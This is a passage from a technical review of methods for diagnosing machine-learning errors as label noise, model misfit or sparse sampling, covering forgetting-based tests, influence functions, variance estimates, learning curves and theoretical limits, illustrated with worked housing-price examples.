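| The old town | 150 | 60% | 5% | 5% | 90% | Complex relationship |
| Farmhouses | 10 | 90% | 10% | 70% | 20% | Sparse sampling |

Each farmhouse accounts for 10 per cent of its row, so those percentages are very uncertain. Repeating the procedure with the halves swapped would give every house a forgetting time and double the number of farmhouses in the table. A region with no training points is the clearest case of sparse sampling, but it has no histories.

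Maini and colleagues tested the method on individual points, and applying it to regions raises two problems. The first is that clerks in a district may make the same mistake in every record. Half B will then contain the mistake too, so training on it won't push the network to forget the false labels, and the false records will look like ordinary or complex cases. The second problem is omitted variables. Suppose most houses of a certain description sell quickly, but those with a rotten roof do not, and the data don't record the roof's condition. The network will probably soon forget the slow sales, as if their labels were wrong.

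### What second-split forgetting requires

The network must first fit every point in half A, including the wrong labels, because a model cannot forget a point it never learned. Large neural networks can do this, but a linear model of house sales or a deliberately restricted network usually cannot. The procedure also needs a second round of training, or two more full rounds if the analyst swaps the halves. Each network learns from only half the data, so it may be less accurate in sparse regions than the model the analyst wants to diagnose.

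The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, also affects forgetting. A large network can learn B without forgetting anything from A if the rate is very low, but training can fail and the network can forget nearly everything if it is very high. At reasonable rates, forgetting times were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between runs with different random seeds, compared with 0.52 for learning times. The correlation of forgetting times between two network architectures was 0.63.

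Another difficulty is that Maini and colleagues deliberately define a complex example imprecisely, as one from a group that needs either a more flexible model or more examples than the rest of the data. In their image test, complex examples were photos mixed with digits, and in their proof they came from groups with a weak signal. In both cases, half B contained plenty of similar examples. A complex group with few examples could have the same history as a rare group. Collecting more data might help in either case, but the history would not show whether the model also needs to be more flexible.

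### A benchmark of thirteen methods

Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, reviewed 18 methods that score how hard training points are. By their count, earlier papers had measured how well five of these methods detect random label errors, but none had measured detection of rare points. They then compared 13 methods in more than 14,000 set-ups, mainly with MNIST and CIFAR-10, where fewer than 0.5 per cent of the original labels are wrong. They planted three broad kinds of fault:

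- **Mislabelled points** had either a random wrong label or a more plausible one, such as a 1 labelled as a 7 or a car labelled as a truck.
- **Out-of-distribution points** were either altered, for example by adding noise, or unrelated to the task, such as a photo among handwritten digits.
- **Atypical points** were valid but unusual images, such as an object partly outside the frame or magnified to twice its normal size.

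The proportion of affected points ranged from 10 to 50 per cent for label errors and altered images, and from 5 to 25 per cent for unrelated and atypical images. Detection generally became less accurate as this proportion increased. Random wrong labels and unrelated images were much easier to detect than plausible wrong labels and atypical images. This matters for Maini and colleagues' results because they planted only random label errors.

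The best methods overall were those that track the model's output for each label during training. They include dataset cartography, Data-IQ and the area under the margin, which takes the model's raw score for the recorded label, subtracts the highest score for any other label, and averages the difference over all epochs. To identify ambiguous points, Data-IQ averages *p*(1 − *p*) over the epochs, while cartography uses the variability of *p*. If *p* stays at 0.5, Data-IQ's average is at its maximum of 0.25 and the variability is zero. If *p* alternates between 0 and 1, the average is zero and the variability is at its maximum of 0.5. However, both methods rank hard points mainly by average confidence, and the benchmark found no significant difference between methods of the same type.

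Measuring the distance from a point to the centre of its class worked very well for plausible label errors. Methods based on the size of the gradient, which shows how strongly a point affects the model's parameters, did well when few points were faulty but did worse than other methods when there were more. Tests on chest X-rays led to similar conclusions.

The benchmark measured whether each method could separate faulty points from normal ones. A method that gives high scores to both mislabelled and atypical points does well in both tests, but an analyst cannot use its score to decide whether to correct a label or collect more data. Seedat and colleagues acknowledge that these methods cannot identify which type of difficulty a dataset contains. They left out second-split forgetting, which was designed to separate the types, because it requires training on additional data.

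### Results from 2026

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, found a way to separate hard images from mislabelled ones in a single round of training. They tracked the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures its uncertainty. The entropy curves for a mislabelled skin image and a correctly labelled but difficult one were almost indistinguishable, so the method counts entropy as positive when the model predicts the recorded label and negative when it predicts another, then adds up the values over all epochs.

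For example, a difficult image and a mislabelled image might both have entropies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 over three epochs. If the model's prediction differs from the difficult image's label only in the first epoch, that image's total is −0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.5. If the prediction differs from the mislabelled image's label in every epoch, that image's total is −2.3. To choose a threshold, Li and colleagues give some training images a meaningless extra label and use the average total of those images. The method outperformed earlier ones at finding wrong labels in medical images. However, a correctly labelled image so rare that the model never predicts its label would also have a negative total.

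Daga and Ramu studied forgetting in pretrained image models during fine-tuning on retinal scans and bird photos. They fitted a forgetting rate to each image and compared the resulting image rankings between runs. The correlation between runs of the same architecture was 0.37 to 0.59. On the retinal scans, it was 0.45 for one architecture and 0.59 for the other, but only 0.30 between the two architectures. The difficulty of an image therefore depends partly on the model, so an analyst should record the training history of the model that made the errors.

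For language models, Shevchenko and Bruches fine-tuned a Russian version of BERT on three datasets. They removed the examples with the lowest cartography confidence, retrained the model and measured F1, averaged over the classes:

| Task | Training examples | Removed | F1 with all data | F1 after cartography | F1 after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions | 49,123 | 9.3% | 0.935 | 0.926 | 0.924 |
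| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable Russian | 8,524 | 14.5% | 0.664 | 0.644 | 0.630 |
| Deciding whether one text implies another | 2,337 | 11.0% | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.585 |

Removing examples by confidence was less harmful than removing them at random, but it never improved on training with the full dataset. In the Russian acceptability task, 1,160 of the 1,234 removed sentences came from the much smaller "unacceptable" class. Low confidence may therefore have reflected the rarity of that class as well as wrong labels. Each experiment used a single random seed, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

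### Tracing a prediction to its training points

Influence functions connect a test error to particular training points. They estimate how a prediction, or its loss, would change if an analyst removed one training point and retrained the model. The influence of training point *z′* on test case *z* is

$$I(z',z)=\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The gradient ∇*L* describes how the loss on a point changes with each of the model's parameters. *H* describes the curvature of the average training loss, so it determines how far the parameters would move if *z′* were removed. Dividing *I* by the number of training points gives the estimated change in loss. If *I* is positive, removing *z′* would increase the loss on *z*, so *z′* is helpful; if *I* is negative, *z′* is harmful.

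For example, if four houses sold for 190, 200, 210 and 400 (thousand), a model that predicts their average price gives 250. The influence formula estimates that removing the most expensive house would change the prediction by (250 − 400)/4 = −37.5. The true change is −50, because the other three prices average 200. With 1,000 houses, the estimate and the true change would be almost equal. In this example, the approximation is worst when there are few training points, as in a sparsely sampled region.

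A point's influence on itself can indicate a wrong label. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that a mislabelled point often has high self-influence because the model has to adjust to fit it, with little support from other data. The same explanation applies to outliers. However, Myrtakis (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, found that self-influence detected mislabelled points well but that none of the influence measures tested could detect anomalous ones, so a low score is not evidence that a point is typical.

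The most harmful training points for a particular error can also reveal label noise, though less reliably in realistic data. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2025) planted wrong labels in two datasets and examined one misclassified image from each. For a handwritten digit, all ten of the most harmful training points had wrong labels, but for a chest X-ray only three of the ten did.

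Influence is harder to interpret in large language models. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes earlier evidence that influence scores depend largely on the surface structure of texts and do not reliably identify the source of a fact. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested influence on images with wrong labels and on the language model Qwen3-8B with corrupted answers to science questions. How well the faulty examples could be found depended on which hypothetical change to the training the calculation described. Training is also partly random, so a point's influence can differ between runs, and *f-INE* (2025) therefore estimates it with a statistical test.

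### Grouping errors that are wrong for the same reason

*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) introduces InfEmbed, a method that uses influence to find weak slices. It treats two test cases as misclassified for the same reason if each training point has a similar influence on both. Comparing the influence of every training point would take a lot of computation, so InfEmbed compresses each gradient into an influence embedding, usually of 100 numbers. The dot product of a training point's embedding and a test case's embedding approximates the influence of the training point on the test case. InfEmbed then clusters the test cases by their embeddings.

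If the calculation uses only the network's last layer, the similarity of two cases is

$$(\mathbf y-\mathbf p)^{\top}(\mathbf y'-\mathbf p')\;\times\;\mathbf x^{\top}\mathbf x'$$

where **y** marks the true class, **p** contains the predicted probabilities and **x** is the network's internal representation of the input. Suppose a model gives two cats a probability of 0.8 of being dogs. The first factor is then 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, so the errors count as similar if the images also have similar representations. If one of the animals were a dog that the model took for a cat with the same probability, the factor would be −1.28, which would keep the errors apart.

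Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed with Domino in the 1,235 settings with known weak slices that Eyuboglu and colleagues had created. The table shows the share of the ten most typical members of a discovered slice that belonged to the planted one:

| Data | Method | Rare slices | Misleading correlations | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | Domino | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| Photos | InfEmbed | 65% | 55% | 67% |
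| Medical images | Domino | 39% | 60% | 58% |
| Medical images | InfEmbed | 57% | 62% | 73% |
| Brain recordings | Domino | 60% | 55% | 90% |
| Brain recordings | InfEmbed | 64% | 65% | 81% |

InfEmbed did better in every category except noisy labels in brain recordings. On another benchmark, with artificial images, it found 91 per cent of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85 per cent for the best earlier method. But its false discovery rate was higher, at 15 per cent compared with 7 per cent.

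An analyst can investigate the cause by looking at a slice's "opponents", the training points with the most harmful total influence on it. If these points have wrong labels, label noise is likely. If they are correctly labelled members of a similar class, the model may be unable to follow the boundary between the classes. In ImageNet, for example, the strongest opponents of a slice of sidewinders were horned vipers, another kind of snake. Another slice combined vine snakes with analogue clocks. All the opponents shown for it contained a clock hand, which the model apparently confused with a snake.

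Wang and colleagues also created an error with a known cause in a network that sorted X-rays into five age groups. They added a mark, such as a stripe, to every mid-puberty training image but to none of the test images. The network then misclassified mid-puberty images without the mark. InfEmbed found the resulting weak slice for each of three types of mark, and about 80 per cent of the slice's opponents were training images with the mark. The analyst still has to notice what the opponents have in common.

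The test labels can be wrong as well. InfEmbed found a slice of 139 news articles that were mostly labelled "science and technology", although the model usually predicted "business". Many were about technology companies, so the model's answer was often reasonable. This was one of nine slices that together contained 452 articles and more than nine-tenths of the model's errors on the test set. The model's accuracy on these articles was only 3 per cent. The accuracy is this low partly because the method uses the test labels to group similar mistakes. An analyst therefore cannot assign a new, unlabelled article to one of these slices, and would need a separate rule based on the inputs to predict where the model will fail.

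## The view that the error should be split statistically

The methods described so far look for signs of a cause. Supporters of a statistical approach would rather estimate how much of a region's error is noise, bias and variance, and then repair the largest part. Chen and colleagues made the case for this in their study of models that serve some groups of people worse than others. Each group's error is the sum of three terms, so the gap between two groups is the sum of three differences:

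$$\text{gap}=\big|(N_0-N_1)+(B_0-B_1)+(V_0-V_1)\big|$$

*N*, *B* and *V* are the average noise, bias and variance in groups 0 and 1. Differences between the groups in these terms can cancel. In the earlier table of three regions, region S has 0.20 more variance and 0.01 more squared bias than region N, but 0.21 less noise. The two regions therefore have equal error, although region S needs more data and region N needs better records.

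### Estimating variance by resampling

Analysts usually have only one training set, but they can imitate fresh ones with a technique called the bootstrap. They draw points at random from the training set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, and then fit the model again. After many rounds, the scatter of the predictions for a case gives an estimate of its variance. Cooper and colleagues did this with 101 resamples. If *B*₁ of the *B* models predict one class and *B*₀ predict the other, the chance that two of the models agree is

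$$1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

When 80 of 101 models predict that a house will sell and 21 predict that it won't, the chance that two of them picked at random agree is 0.67. In a census dataset, random forests agreed less often about men than about women, while in the COMPAS data they agreed about equally often for each racial group. Cooper and colleagues found that most standard fairness datasets show only small gaps between groups once this disagreement is taken into account. A gap measured with a single model may therefore be partly due to chance in its training sample.

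Resampling cannot supply missing cases. If the training set contains three farmhouses, about 5 per cent of the resamples contain none of them, and the rest contain only copies of those three. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) found that networks trained on bootstrap resamples still underestimated the variance. A popular alternative is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. Their disagreement reflects only the randomness of training. It leaves out the variation in predictions from one dataset to another, which sparse sampling increases.

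Noise and bias are harder to estimate, but noise does not depend on the model, so it cancels when an analyst compares two models in the same region. In both regions N and C of the earlier table, the current model has an error of 0.30 and a variance of 0.04, which leaves 0.26 for noise and squared bias together. The more flexible model has a variance of 0.08 in both regions and an error of 0.34 in N and 0.14 in C, which leaves 0.26 in N and 0.06 in C. Its squared bias is therefore 0.20 lower than the current model's in C and the same in N. The comparison does not reveal bias that both models share. The cancellation is only approximate when predictions are scored as right or wrong, because Domingos's formula then multiplies the noise by a factor that depends on the model.

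### Learning curves for each group

Before paying for more data, an analyst can estimate how much they would help. Chen and colleagues train the model on random subsets of the existing data, record each group's error at each size, and fit a curve:

$$\text{error}(n)=\alpha\,n^{-\beta}+\delta$$

Here *n* is the number of training points from the group. The term *αn*^−*β* is the part of the error that shrinks as data are added, and *δ* is the part that would remain with unlimited data.

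Suppose two groups, P and Q, both have an error of 0.30 with 100 training points each. P has *α* = 2, *β* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.10, while Q has *α* = 0.2, *β* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.28.

| Training points from the group | Error in P | Error in Q |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 1,600 | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| Unlimited | 0.10 | 0.28 |

An analyst with 100 points per group can measure only the first three rows, but these show that P suffers from sparse sampling and Q does not. They do not show what is wrong with Q, because *δ* combines noise with the bias that more data would not remove. Q's 0.28 could be 0.25 noise and 0.03 bias, or the reverse, and a more flexible model would help much more in the second case.

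The value of *δ* is also hard to estimate from small samples. The curve 1.64*n*^−0.37, which has a *δ* of zero, gives errors of 0.50, 0.39 and 0.30 in the first three rows, almost the same as P's. But it predicts an error of 0.11 with 1,600 points, where the true figure is 0.15, and no error with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty in a simulation where they knew the true noise. A learning curve is therefore better at showing that more data will help than at showing where the improvement will stop.

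### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues applied these methods to three real datasets. In the first, a random forest used census data on 32,561 people, excluding gender, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. It missed 44.8 per cent of the high-earning women and 38.8 per cent of the high-earning men. Among people with lower incomes, it wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1 per cent of the men and 3.3 per cent of the women.

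Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people narrowed the gap in missed high earners by 40 per cent. The fitted curves suggest that with unlimited data of the same kind, this gap would be about 4 percentage points, but the gap in false predictions of a high income would stay at about 8 points.

Noise may explain part of the difference. The lowest achievable error rate, estimated with a nearest-neighbour method, was 10 to 19 per cent for men and 4 to 7 per cent for women. Some difference is expected because 30 per cent of the men had high incomes, compared with 10 per cent of the women, so a model that always predicted a low income would be wrong three times as often for men.

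Chen and colleagues decide which new variables to collect by dividing people into clusters and looking for those with a large gap in error rates between groups. One such cluster was managers and executives, who made up 12 per cent of the sample. The model missed 41.2 per cent of the high-earning women in this cluster but only 15.7 per cent of the high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54.3 per cent of the women and 46.1 per cent of the men. The recorded features may explain managers' salaries better for men than for women, so Chen and colleagues suggest recording more detailed categories of managerial work, though they did not test whether this would help.

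The second study used a logistic regression to predict which of 25,879 intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Its inputs were the 10,000 most frequent words in notes from the patients' first 48 hours. The error was lowest for the 832 Hispanic patients, not for the 18,377 white patients, so group size did not explain the model's errors. Some of the gaps in error between ethnic groups narrowed as the training set grew.

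The researchers then clustered the notes into 50 topics using a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together. For notes about cancer, error rates ranged from 12 per cent for Hispanic patients to 30 per cent for patients recorded as "other". The learning curves for cancer patients suggested that more data would not reduce the errors, so Chen and colleagues recommend collecting laboratory results and more detailed medical histories. But a flat curve could also mean that a logistic regression on word counts is too simple for these notes. In that case, a model that uses word order might do better without any new variables.

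In the third study, a random forest predicted the star ratings of 13,244 book reviews from their text. Of these reviews, 18 per cent were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for these reviews and 0.224 for reviews of books by men. The fitted values of *δ* were nearly equal, at 0.0013 and 0.0011, so Chen and colleagues concluded that the two groups differed in bias or variance rather than noise. If *δ* were this small, a model trained on enough reviews could predict ratings almost perfectly. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that the curves had not levelled off.

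A more direct experiment supports the diagnosis of sparse sampling. The researchers kept the number of training reviews for male authors at 1,939 and raised the number for female authors from a tenth of that to an equal number. With a linear regression, the error for female authors fell far below the error for male authors. Collecting more reviews for female authors could therefore close the gap.

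### When more data from a group do not help

A group's learning curve depends on what the model can learn from the other groups' data. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each group in preliminary tests, both groups' error rates rose because neither model could learn from the other group's data.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues studied this effect by varying a group's share of the training data from 0 to 100 per cent while keeping the total fixed. They started with models trained on a random sample of each dataset, then trained the last layer further on these mixtures. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether the mixture contained only older patients or none. A skin-lesion model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source if the mixture contained no images from that source.

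Neither scarcity nor poor accuracy reliably predicted which groups would benefit. X-rays of patients with support devices made up less than 20 per cent of the original training data, but increasing their share did not reduce the model's loss on these patients. When Alloula and colleagues tried to fit power-law curves to each group's loss, small changes in the data changed the curves considerably, so they used straight lines instead.

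The best predictor was the distance between two groups in the model's internal representation. Alloula and colleagues measured this distance between cases with the same label, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (distributions that do not overlap). They proved that if the distance is at most *ε*, changing the groups' shares can change a group's accuracy by at most 2*ε* plus the change in overall accuracy. For example, if the distance is 0.01 and overall accuracy stays the same, a group's accuracy can change by at most 2 percentage points.

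In tests, more separated groups did depend more on their share of the data, including when the researchers trained models from scratch. With two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race made little difference, but balancing it by image type raised average group accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points.

Sparse sampling is therefore probably not reducing accuracy for a small group that the model represents in the same way as other groups. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' curves, because those describe adding data, whereas Alloula and colleagues kept the total fixed, so more cases from one group meant fewer from another. But Chen and colleagues' fits are unstable, which is a reason not to extrapolate far from them. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It calculates bias and variance for two groups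 in a simplified neural network and reports error curves that fall more than once, which a power law cannot fit.

### Two estimates of variance from one network

Resampling and learning curves require fitting the model many times. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) uses two methods to estimate the variance of a single prediction from one trained network, and compares the results to distinguish noise from sparse sampling.

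The method comes from linear regression, where the prediction for a new case *x* is a weighted sum of the training outcomes:

$$\hat y(x)=\sum_i a_i(x)\,y_i$$

The weights *aᵢ(x)* depend only on the inputs. If the noise in outcome *yᵢ* has variance *σᵢ²* and is independent of the noise in the other outcomes, the variance of the prediction is the sum of *aᵢ(x)*²*σᵢ²*. The weights are known but the noise variances are not, and the two estimates substitute different values for the variances.

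The estimate called Ho, short for "homoscedastic", treats the noise as equal everywhere. It uses the average squared error on the training data, *σ̂²*, for every point:

$$\text{Ho}(x)=\hat\sigma^2\sum_i a_i(x)^2$$

Ho is large when a few points carry most of the weight, as tends to happen in a sparse region.

The estimate called HeC3 allows the noise to vary ("heteroscedastic") by using each training point's own error. Imagine deleting training point *i* and fitting the model again. The prediction for *x* then changes by *aᵢ(x)ûᵢ*, where

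$$\hat u_i=\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}$$

Here *eᵢ* is the error on point *i*, and *hᵢ* is the point's leverage, which measures how strongly its own outcome affects its own prediction. *ûᵢ* is the error the model would make on point *i* if it had not been trained on that point. In the earlier example of four houses with an average price of 250, the most expensive house sold for 400. Its error is 150 and its leverage is 1/4, so *û* is 200. Its weight is also 1/4, so deleting it changes the prediction by exactly 50, a change that the influence formula only approximated.

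HeC3 is the sum of the squares of these changes over all training points:

$$\text{HeC3}(x)=\sum_i a_i(x)^2\,\hat u_i^2$$

Dividing HeC3 by Ho gives

$$\frac{\text{HeC3}(x)}{\text{Ho}(x)}=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma^2}\sum_i \omega_i(x)\,\hat u_i^2,\qquad \omega_i(x)=\frac{a_i(x)^2}{\sum_j a_j(x)^2}$$

The ratio compares the errors on the training points that matter most for *x* with the average error in the whole dataset.

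For an invented example, suppose that the prediction in each region is simply the average of the outcomes recorded there, and that *σ̂²* is 4:

| Region | Training points | *û²* of each point | Ho | HeC3 | HeC3/Ho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburbs | 100 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Farmhouses | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| District with careless records | 100 | 16 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 4 |
| Old town | 100 | 16 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 4 |

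Both estimates are high for the farmhouses, which indicates sparse sampling. In the district with careless records, only the ratio is high, which indicates noise.

Late in training, a neural network behaves approximately like a linear model whose inputs are gradients, the rates at which its output changes with each parameter. Nodet and George therefore put these gradients into the same formulas. A network with a million parameters would require matrices with a trillion entries, so they use an approximation that handles each layer separately.

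### Tests with noisy and missing groups

Nodet and George first used artificial data in which two classes form spirals that overlap near the centre. HeC3 was high relative to Ho in the overlap, where the network often misclassified training points. Ho was relatively high in the tails of the spirals, where there were few points.

They found a similar pattern in a dataset of Californian house prices. Ho was relatively high in areas with few districts and in areas with only poor districts, which were rare in the training data. HeC3 was relatively high in dense areas where house values differed widely between neighbouring districts. The pattern is plausible, but nobody knows what caused the errors in these areas. Such differences in value could reflect noise, an omitted variable or a complex relationship.

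Nodet and George tested the estimates on errors with known causes, using MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They randomly merged each dataset's ten classes into two and trained a network to tell them apart. In each run, they gave random labels to all training images of one original class and removed another original class from the training data. In one run, the trousers had random labels and the bags were missing.

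They then tested whether the estimates could identify test images from the two damaged classes. In a retraining test, they continued training the network after one of two repairs, either correcting the random labels or adding the missing class, and left the other fault in place. A test image counted as improved if the network had misclassified it before the repair and classified it correctly afterwards. The table shows AUROCs averaged over five runs:

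| Dataset | What the score had to identify | Ho | HeC3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Images from the noisy class | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Images from the missing class | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Images improved by correcting labels | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Images improved by adding the missing class | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| MNIST | Images from the noisy class | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
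| MNIST | Images from the missing class | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| MNIST | Images improved by correcting labels | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| MNIST | Images improved by adding the missing class | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The ratio identified the noisy class almost perfectly and predicted well which images would benefit from corrected labels. The two results are not independent, because correcting the labels mainly helps images from the noisy class. Completely random labels are also an extreme fault, and a district with one wrong record in ten would be harder to detect.

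The missing class was harder to find. Ho and HeC3 scored about 0.7 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.8 on MNIST, and the Fashion-MNIST scores varied widely between runs. Nodet and George advise correcting labels where HeC3 is high and Ho is low, and adding data where both are high.

The ratio alone is not enough to choose between these repairs. The paper writes the ratio as Ho/HeC3 in the retraining test, but the advice to correct labels fits the results only if the ratio is HeC3/Ho, as in the detection test. In that case, a high ratio also predicted, though less well, which images would benefit from adding the missing class.

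A simpler experiment shows how sparse sampling can raise the ratio. The researchers trained a network on points from the curve sin(*x*)/*x*, with equal noise everywhere but few points near the peak. HeC3 matched the true variance there, while Ho severely underestimated it. The ratio must therefore have been high near the peak, even though the data there were no noisier than elsewhere. Ho accounts only for new noise on the same inputs, whereas a fresh sample would also move the few points near the peak.

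The estimates take little computation. On CIFAR-10, Nodet and George used them to predict which photos a network would misclassify. HeC3 reached an AUROC of 0.86 with one type of network and 0.75 with another. The disagreement among ten separately trained networks reached 0.88 and 0.80. For the second type, HeC3 took minutes, while training the ten networks took hours.

### Why misfit can look like noise

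The old town in the invented table has the same values as the district with carelessly kept records, but its prices could be accurate. If the model is too simple to fit them, it makes large errors on the training points there, and those errors enter *û* just as errors from wrong records would. HeC3 then rises while Ho does not, and an analyst relying on the ratio would correct labels that are already right.

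Neither estimate measures the bias itself. None of the faults that Nodet and George planted was a complex relationship that the network failed to learn, so their scores do not measure how often the method would confuse misfit with noise.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman demonstrate the confusion that the *JUCAL* paper warns about, using an ensemble of networks that each predict both an outcome and its noise. Their artificial data follow

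$$y=\sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right)+\text{noise},\qquad \text{noise variance}=x^4$$

For *x* below 0.4, the curve has more than seven full waves and almost no noise. For higher *x*, the curve is simple and the noise is large. The networks failed to learn the waves, and in that region they overestimated aleatoric uncertainty and underestimated epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues recommend assessing bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds.

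### Groups with different inputs

Two groups can also have different error rates because they contain different kinds of cases. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) check for this in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* by reweighting the whole population to have the same mix of inputs as a group, then comparing the two error rates. Each case's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with those inputs belongs to the group. If the reweighted population has the same error as the group, the difference in inputs explains the gap.

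Suppose two estate agencies each sell 100 homes. North sells 80 flats and 20 houses, and South sells 20 flats and 80 houses. A model that predicts whether a home will sell within a month is wrong for 10 per cent of flats and 40 per cent of houses at both agencies. Its error rate is 16 per cent for North and 34 per cent for South. Reweighting all 200 homes to match South's mix of flats and houses also gives an error rate of 34 per cent, so an analyst should investigate why the model does badly on houses rather than look for a problem specific to South.

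Now suppose the error rates at South are 20 per cent for flats and 50 per cent for houses. South's overall rate is then 44 per cent, and its reweighted rate is 40.8 per cent. Some of the gap remains, so South's sales differ from North's even for the same type of home. South may keep worse records, for example, or an unrecorded quantity may affect its sales.

Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to racial and ethnic groups in census survey data from California. Differences in inputs explained much of the gaps between groups in how accurately income was predicted, but generally not the gaps for public health insurance. Adding race or ethnicity to the insurance model's inputs also improved its predictions for nearly all groups. People with the same original inputs therefore had different chances of having public insurance, depending on their group, which points to omitted variables.

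A model may still be improvable even when the gap has been explained. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish errors due to a poor fit from errors that even the best model would make. In the first estate-agency example, the model could be wrong about 40 per cent of houses because their sales are unpredictable, because it was trained on too few houses, or because it is too simple.

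A related method splits the gap into a part due to the mix of cases and a part due to different results for similar cases. In the second example, the gap between the agencies is 28 percentage points. South's mix of homes accounts for 18 of these points, calculated at North's error rates, and South's higher error rates for the same type of home account for the other 10. Analysts often want to divide the second part among individual features. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) shows that this can attribute differences to the wrong source whenever the method depends on how the inputs are distributed.

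Reweighting is useful for groups such as agencies or ethnicities, where many members have the same inputs as people or homes outside the group. It cannot diagnose a region defined by a rule on the features. If the region consists of houses built before 1900 outside the ring road, no home elsewhere has the same inputs, so every home outside the region gets a weight of zero. The method then compares the region with itself and always attributes the gap to the inputs.

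## Whether label noise can be told from a complex relationship

The methods described so far repeatedly failed to distinguish label noise from complex relationships. A better method cannot always tell them apart, because both can produce exactly the same data.

### One set of sales, two explanations

Suppose eight flats sell along one street, 100 metres apart:

| Distance along the street (metres) | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
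|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (thousand) | 223 | 296 | 201 | 287 | 237 | 235 | 289 | 200 |

Perhaps position doesn't matter, and prices scatter around an average of 246 with a variance of about 1,560. But the following formula, with *x* in metres, also gives all eight prices to the nearest thousand:

$$\text{price}=250+50\,\sin(x/10)$$

Under this formula, prices rise and fall every 63 metres, as they might if pleasant and unpleasant blocks alternated. Position then determines the price exactly, so there is no noise.

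Under either explanation, a flexible model can fit all eight prices perfectly but would predict the price of a ninth flat badly, because eight sales are too few to trace eleven waves. Any method that uses only this table must give the same diagnosis in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

Label noise and a complex relationship can also be hard to tell apart in ordinary tables with many features. Suppose there are a million equally likely descriptions of a home and the data contain 500 sales. In about 88 per cent of such samples, no description occurs twice. Suppose also that the data could come from either of two cities. In the first, homes with the same description either always sell within a month or never do, with no pattern across descriptions. In the second, every home has a 50 per cent chance of selling within a month, whatever its description. If no description repeats,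 the 500 outcomes look random in both cities, even though the lowest achievable error rate is zero in the first and 50 per cent in the second.

### Why no rate of convergence can be guaranteed

Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, proved a general limit of this kind. The Bayes error *L*\* is the error rate of the best possible classifier on the given features, which is the noise term for right-or-wrong predictions. Let *φₙ* be any method's estimate of it from *n* cases, and let *aₙ* be any sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly. Then there is a distribution of inputs and outcomes for which

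$$\mathbb{E}\,|\varphi_n-L^*|\ \ge\ a_n\quad\text{for infinitely many } n$$

For example, *aₙ* could be 1/log₁₀ *n*, which is still 0.17 at a million cases and 0.11 at a billion. For any method, there is a distribution for which the method's expected error is at least *aₙ* at infinitely many sample sizes *n*.

Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues extended the result to squared error in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error* (2003). Their proof uses distributions much like those of the two cities, in which the probability of a "yes" at each input is 0, ½ or 1.

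Noise can still be estimated despite the theorem. Devroye and colleagues note that some estimates approach the true value as the amount of data grows. But without assumptions about the data, nobody can state a sample size that guarantees a good estimate. The theorem also doesn't imply that every dataset is difficult, since the distribution on which an estimate does badly may be unusual.

### What smoothness buys

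The usual assumption is that the true mean outcome *m(x)* changes only gradually. A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant *K* such that

$$|m(x)-m(z)|\le K\,|x-z|$$

for all inputs *x* and *z*. Suppose an analyst knows that the typical price on the street changes by at most 0.1 (thousand) per metre. The first two flats are 100 metres apart, so position can explain at most 10 of the 73 by which their prices differ. The rest must be noise. This assumption excludes the sine wave, which changes by up to 5 per metre. However, the eight sales cannot show whether the assumption is true.

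If the function is smooth, neighbouring points have nearly the same mean, so the difference between their outcomes is mostly noise. Devroye and colleagues use this to estimate the noise as

$$\hat L=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_{j(i)}-y_i\big)^2$$

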